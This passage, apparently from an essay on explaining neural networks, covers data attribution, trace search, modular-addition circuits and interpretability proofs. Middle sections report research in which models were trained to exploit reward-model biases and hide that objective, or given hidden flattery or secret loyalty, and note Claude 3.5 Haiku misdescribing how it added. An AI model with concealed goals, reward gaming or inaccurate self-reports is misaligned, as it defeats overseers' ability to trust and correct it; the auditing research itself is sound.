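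Earlier methods aimed to predict how a newly trained model would behave on average without a given example. Ilyas and Engstrom wanted to predict how a particular model would have behaved without it, which requires a fixed seed. If the starting point and data order varied, even a perfect method couldn't make that prediction, because part of the difference between the original and retrained models would have nothing to do with the removed example.

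To test their predictions, they removed random subsets of the training data and retrained. When they removed 1 per cent of an image classifier's training data, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, because a straight-line estimate gets worse further from the original run.

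Each question takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, but the answer covers every training example at once. If that ratio held for OPEN-1B, Gensyn's cluster could estimate the influence of all 332 million documents on one output in three to five months, and would need the same time again for a second output.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method appears to conflict with the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, in which changing one weight at the start of training led to a very different network. If training always magnified small changes so unpredictably, nobody could forecast the effect of removing data with a straight line. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that their method works only when training responds smoothly to changes in the data. With many standard recipes it doesn't, so engineers often have to modify the recipe first, or begin the analysis after a few hundred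 steps, which leaves out the influence of the earliest data. Starting later fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training becomes much steadier after a brief initial period. But if engineers modify the recipe, they are explaining a different network from the one the original recipe would have produced.

### More questions from fewer replays

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to spread the computation over many questions. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of several outputs as easily as a single output, so they chose informative mixtures and used the results to estimate the answer for each output. Their tests included fine-tuning a 92-million-weight language model on 2,048 passages from short stories.

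They first ran the full method, with a separate replay for each of 500 questions. Its predictions of the effect of removing 1 per cent of the passages had an average correlation of 0.995 with the results of 300 real retrainings. For the same 500 questions, their best method for using fewer replays reached 0.39 with 50 replays and 0.55 with 100. That was better than the other ways of reducing the number of replays, but much less accurate than the full method. Neither these tests nor the one on Gemma-2B traced a model's behaviour back through its original training.

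In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) criticises a different shortcut, estimating the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their separate influences. This can fail badly when the examples resemble each other. If a phone number appears in two documents, removing either document may change almost nothing, while removing both makes the model forget the number. One artist's works are this kind of group, so the problem matters to anyone who wants to know what a model learned from them.

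Gunn's method repeats the training calculation many times in a modified arithmetic that also records how the result curves as the data change. Researchers can then use the stored results to answer questions that nobody had thought of during training. Gunn proved that the error can be made as small as desired if training meets a precise stability condition. The only test so far used a tiny language model trained to write names. Gunn predicted how deleting the 18 names containing an "x" would affect the model's loss on "max", and estimates that included the curvature were more accurate than straight-line estimates.

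### What the influential examples have in common

Even an accurate list of influential examples may not be easy to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the approximate methods used on language models find the examples one would expect. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences like "the boy hurt himself" that show a certain grammatical pattern. They took test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked how often the sentences appeared among the ten examples that each method ranked most influential.

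The results depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right pattern. For "himself" and similar words, the best figure was 30 per cent, although an ordinary keyword search found the right kind of sentence every time. Facts were difficult too. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top-ranked sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

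A low score doesn't necessarily mean the method was wrong, since a model may learn about "himself" partly from sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee". Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this idea on 15 grammatical patterns, using about 5,700 GPU-hours for retraining. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern harmed the model's grammar more than removing the same number of random sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment also suggests that models learn a fact from many sentences. Removing the sentences that named both halves of a fact, along with many that named just one, lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent.

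### Searching for the same words

Searching the training text for phrases from the model's answer takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data comes to 4.6 trillion tokens. It sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The longest match for a phrase is then next to where the phrase would fall in this order, so the program doesn't need to scan the whole text. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

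The tool shows the user up to ten documents for each unusual phrase. When a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found web pages with the same words, which a user could read to check the claim. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. The model might have written the same sentence without that page, and a document can influence an answer without sharing any of its words. Small changes can also hide a source. The tool in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) often failed to rank the true source first for longer code snippets after someone had renamed the variables.

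### An auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover something wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the experiment. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model by testing its behaviour, studying its insides and analysing its training data.

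Several teams identified both the objective and the particular biases. According to the summary, their success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data. The team without that access failed, but this is weak evidence because that team may also have been unlucky or less skilled. Still, the experiment supports the claim that knowing how a model was trained gives investigators an advantage. They can read samples of the data without having the seed or replaying the training, though reading them would have been much less useful if the objective had come from data like the owl-loving teacher's numbers.

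To make auditing easier to study, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another language model to write many opening passages for the investigated model to continue. Tools for examining the model's insides generally helped less.

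None of the tools searched the training data, so these results can't confirm the lesson of the earlier game. But they show that the way a behaviour was trained affects how easily someone can find it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded up to 86.6 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations. A model trained on descriptions of its own fault can probably be led to write another one.

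### Whether a list of causes is an explanation

Accurate attribution does explain something by Woodward's standard, because it answers what-if questions about the data. It can also provide evidence against some accounts of what the model learned. Grosse and colleagues argue that a model reciting a passage can give the same answer as one combining ideas from many sources, and that the influential examples help to tell them apart. A developer who only wants to remove a fault may not need to know more.

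But Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, separate the question of which data contributed from why. They describe an attempt by Zachary Coalson and colleagues to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores had mixed together common words such as "the", isolated odd words in harmless text, and toxic passages. After separating these, the researchers penalised about 2 per cent of the tokens during training, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

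They got this improvement by finding what the influential documents had in common, which the ranking alone hadn't shown. Matlin and colleagues add that even a successful change to the data doesn't prove that the reason for making it was right. To learn how the data shaped the network's calculations, researchers need separate evidence connecting the data to what happens inside the network.

Attribution may show that the sentence about the boy's knee helped a model learn to write "himself" after "the boy hurt", but not which method the model learned. It could have learned to find the subject of the verb, or merely to match the nearest noun, and the sentence would have helped with either. After "the mother of the boy hurt", the first method gives "herself" and the second gives "himself". A developer could therefore use that phrase to test which method the model uses, but only after thinking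 of both.

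## Finding the algorithm inside a trained network

Data attribution couldn't show which method a model uses to choose "himself". To answer that kind of question, researchers can work out what the parts of the trained network calculate. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. In addition modulo 12, 8 + 6 gives 2, because only the remainder after dividing by 12 counts.

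Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 pairs, and the network learned from 30 per cent of them. It had one attention layer followed by a layer of 512 hidden units. Training ran for 40,000 steps, each using all the training pairs. Every step also shrank all the weights slightly, a common practice called weight decay. They published the code, and the rule that generated the data was already known.

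The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but failed on the others, so it had only memorised the answers. Its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved for thousands of steps, then rose to nearly 100 per cent around step 10,000. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The training code doesn't specify that the jump will happen or what method the network will use to add.

### Numbers as angles

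Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding two of them means adding their angles, and a sum that passes a full turn wraps round automatically. The network turns a number a into two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the list from 0 to 112 goes round the circle.

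The network then combines the values for a and b as in two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The output weights contain the values of cos(wc) and sin(wc), so the network can compute the score using only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition.

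Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round than the last, so 3 becomes (−0.901, 0.434) and 6 becomes (0.623, −0.782). The two identities turn these into (−0.223, 0.975), which is where 2 sits on the circle. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, still score 0.62. Adding the scores from a second frequency widens the gap:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
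|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Modulo 113, a single frequency would give some wrong answers a score of 0.998. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

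### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways. They split the weights into waves of different frequencies and found that the output weights consisted almost entirely of waves at those five frequencies. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in about 1.4 million scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered its loss by 70 per cent, which means that the network's other calculations slightly hurt its performance overall.

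According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues showed that the hidden layer produces the right trigonometric values but did not explain how. The identities multiply cosines, whereas a hidden unit only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain this step for a simpler network without attention. In their trained networks, each hidden unit uses one frequency and has its own offset φ, so it receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ). Their theory assumes that the unit squares this total, which is easier to analyse than replacing negatives with zero. The square includes the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), which depends on the sum of a and b. The unit's output weight for answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the offset. When many units with evenly spread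 offsets add their outputs, the terms that still contain φ cancel and leave a score proportional to

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

The first term raises the score of the right answer. The other two raise the scores of the wrong answers 2a and 2b, half as strongly. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the network raises the score of 2, the right answer, and to a lesser extent the scores of 6 and 5. With enough frequencies, the right answer still gets the highest score. No programmer would write addition this way, and someone who saw only the network's correct answers would never discover the method.

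### What the algorithm revealed about training

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did using only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training pairs without them. Until about step 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, its answers to those pairs came to depend more and more on the five frequencies, which showed that it was building the general method even though its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After that, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

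Someone who replayed the training would have had every weight at each of those steps, but wouldn't have known to look at frequency 14.

Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find out which frequencies mattered, and they acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes this as the usual procedure, in which researchers work out the final mechanism and then apply the resulting measure to earlier checkpoints. It also reports a case in which an explanation led to predictions. Vikrant Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general method doesn't, so with enough examples weight decay favours the general method. If that is right, a network that has already learned to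 add should go back to memorising when it trains further on too few examples, and a network trained on an intermediate number should learn to generalise only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions, which concern what would happen under different conditions, as Woodward asks of an explanation.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks trained on the same task can use different algorithms. They called the method above the Clock. When they fixed the attention layer so that it always gave the inputs equal weight, the network used what they called the Pizza. It places the numbers on a circle too, but then takes the point halfway between a and b. The direction of this midpoint from the centre reveals the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The score becomes

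|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

Modulo 7, both 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 give 2. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. On a 12-hour clock face, the Pizza can fail completely. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre and the Pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings.

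The formula therefore predicts which sums a damaged network will get wrong. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network trained modulo 59. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero for some differences between a and b. When they did the same to a Clock network, its accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Both undamaged networks answered every question correctly, so nobody could have told them apart by testing their answers.

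Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by gradually changing how freely the attention layer could vary, and wider networks needed more freedom to become Clocks. This seems to make the method predictable from the training recipe, but they had to train and inspect a great many networks to find the pattern. Circles were less common than the earlier work suggested. By their strict measure, only 34 per cent of the accurate one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. They left the other networks largely unexplained.

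McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later tried to unify the different methods in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare the methods to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each frequency likewise favours some candidate answers over others, and together the frequencies single out one. The theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, four random frequencies give the right answer at least an even chance of beating every rival by a tenth of the maximum score. The researchers found logarithmic growth in several kinds of network and for many moduli.

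Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They looked at the values entering the hidden layer in hundreds of networks, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc of midpoints that defines the Pizza. This is strong evidence about that layer, but it doesn't remove the differences Zhong and colleagues measured in how the scores respond to the inputs. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how similar two networks must be before we say they use the same algorithm. Still, these researchers had the complete recipe and every weight for a task that children can do, and they disagreed about one of the algorithm's central steps more than two years after the first explanation.

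A network can also look unstructured because the investigator has described it in the wrong terms. Earlier researchers studying networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found that the networks used every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabels each number by its exponent. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. Their product, 12, leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, and 5 is the fifth power. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, and in those terms the network's calculation resembles the Clock.

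### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed judging an explanation of a network by the proofs it makes possible rather than by how convincing it sounds. People who understand a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without checking every input, and a better explanation can give a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

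They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different seed, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. By studying one of them closely, the researchers found that it pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies whatever it has attended to. The same explanation fitted the other 150. They then wrote computer-assisted proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees:

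| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split it into its three main paths and check each one | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation doesn't account for small irregularities in the weights. These can't be assumed to cancel out, so the guarantee has to hold even if they combine in the most damaging way possible. The fall from 99.92 to 70.2 per cent gives a rough idea of how much the explanation misses, even for a network this simple.

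Someone who had only replayed the training would have the weights but no explanation of them, so they could use only the first and longest proof. Gross and colleagues point out that knowing the architecture and training procedure isn't enough to simplify a network well, because similar training can produce very different weights.

Progress towards larger networks has been modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a mechanism found on one input also operates on similar inputs, and demonstrates this on an artificial transformer with up to four layers. It also tests whether such proofs help engineers decide which parts of a network to remove, using a network with 1,218 weights. Whether the benefit carries over to real language models is an open question.

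### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that looks for mechanistic explanations it can use to make AI safer, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They worked hard on one with 432 weights but failed to understand it as fully.

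The best-studied networks read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second largest. When the list has two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one, and a network with ten weights can find it. ARC's simplified version of this network has two hidden units whose values never go below zero. If the input is 5 and then 3, the units hold 5 and 0 after the first step. At the next step, the first unit calculates −5 + 0 + 3 = −2, which becomes 0, and the second calculates 5 − 0 − 3 = 2. The first position then scores 0 − 2 = −2 and the second scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the network correctly outputs the second position.

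The trained network works in almost the same way, except that two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC calculated from the weights alone that the network should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, with the mistakes occurring when the two input numbers are almost the same. Measurements matched this rate. Estimating it as precisely by testing the network would have taken tens of thousands of random inputs.

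ARC judges its explanations in two ways. The first is whether an explanation estimates the network's accuracy at least as well as testing the network on random samples would, given the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, counts the facts about the weights that the explanation has to check and then takes as given. Each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit. The total for the ten-weight network was about 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much selection to produce the network. If an explanation needs far more bits than that, something about the network's success remains unexplained.

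The 432-weight network handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One of them, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. The researchers used this idea to build a network that is right 99 per cent of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in theirs. Building a more accurate network didn't tell them how the trained one worked, which counts against treating Feynman's blackboard as a sufficient test. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

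ARC's standard is unusually strict, and many useful explanations would fail it. However, ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows explanations as large and as incomprehensible as the network, provided an algorithm can use them to estimate what the network will do. Such an explanation might help people foresee a rare and dangerous failure, but they might still understand the network no better than before.

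### How far inspection reaches in language models

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which publishes much of the company's interpretability research, says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers can still know a good deal about particular behaviours. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

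*The Story So Far*, a commentator's summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that methods which had worked on simplified networks failed on real language models, and that different teams mapping the same model reported different results. It gives no failure rate, and the AuditBench results are better evidence. In those results, tools that look inside the models generally helped less than the best tool that doesn't.

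Inspection also falls short of the standards we applied to the training recipe. We can't use it to rebuild a large language model, and no explanation of one is both short and close to complete. But inspection can succeed where the recipe gives little help, as it did in the forecasts made with persona vectors.

### Watching the structure form

In her 2023 essay "Interpretability Creationism", Naomi Saphra argued that researchers who study only finished networks are like biologists who try to explain animals without evolution. These researchers may assume every part of a network has a purpose, when some parts are left over from an earlier stage of training.

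The addition networks contain possible examples. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network relied mainly on three circles, and its three others reached only 16.7 per cent accuracy by themselves. They suspect that the extra circles formed early to compensate for the main ones' weaknesses and became less important as training continued, but testing this conjecture would require the checkpoints. The main network of Nanda and colleagues had a sixth frequency in its input weights that later parts hardly used. Someone looking for that frequency's function in the finished network might never find one.

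A research programme called developmental interpretability looks for the stages in which such structures form. Some of its researchers use singular learning theory to measure how much a network's weights can vary around their current values before the loss rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ indicates how many weights effectively matter. In the one-weight network, the qualifying weights form an interval whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, they form a narrow band around the curve ab = 3. The band's area is also proportional to √ε, so λ is still ½, reflecting that only the product of the two weights matters. When λ changes between checkpoints, the network may have entered a new stage, but researchers have to look inside it to find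 out what changed.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied simple networks trained on modular addition. It extracted the offsets of the waves in their weights, then built idealised networks with the same offsets but clean waves in place of the uneven ones. When the offsets came from checkpoints where the real network had memorised its training pairs but couldn't yet generalise, the idealised network could already solve many unseen pairs. The effect was even larger for networks trained on so many wrong answers that they never learned to generalise. These scored 0.40 per cent, while their idealised versions scored 95.8 per cent. The researchers supplied the clean waves, so the real networks didn't have the whole working method, but clean waves wouldn't have helped if the offsets hadn't already fitted together. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm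 that was already there.

He and colleagues trace the structure back to the starting weights. Random weights contain a little of every frequency, and during training one frequency comes to dominate each hidden unit. They proved, for a simplified version of training, that this is the frequency that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves start closest to the right alignment. It grows exponentially faster than the others. So before training one of these networks, someone with the seed could generate the starting weights, split them into waves, and predict which frequency each unit will settle on. This is one of the few cases in which anyone can predict something specific from the seed without running the training. But He and colleagues knew to look for frequencies only because earlier researchers had found them in trained networks.

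*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to remove that dependence by deriving the waves from statistics of the training data. It points out that waves' ability to represent modular addition doesn't explain why gradient descent finds them. Knowing the mechanism also helps researchers judge changes to the training recipe. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a different learning rule produced networks that used the same kind of waves but spread the computation over more frequencies. Accuracy alone wouldn't have shown this difference.

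ARC expects that explaining larger networks will also require their training history. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that works well for networks with random weights, and says that trained ones will probably require access to the path the weights took. One reason is that a network's structure might be impossible to recover from its final weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code in a realistic time, except by running it. If training produced weights like that, inspecting them afterwards would not reveal the structure, but someone who had watched it form might still be able to describe it. ARC therefore hopes to record each new structure as training adds it, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The post suggests that explaining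 AlphaZero may take both the short program and seed that specify it and a series of longer programs, each faster to run than the one before.
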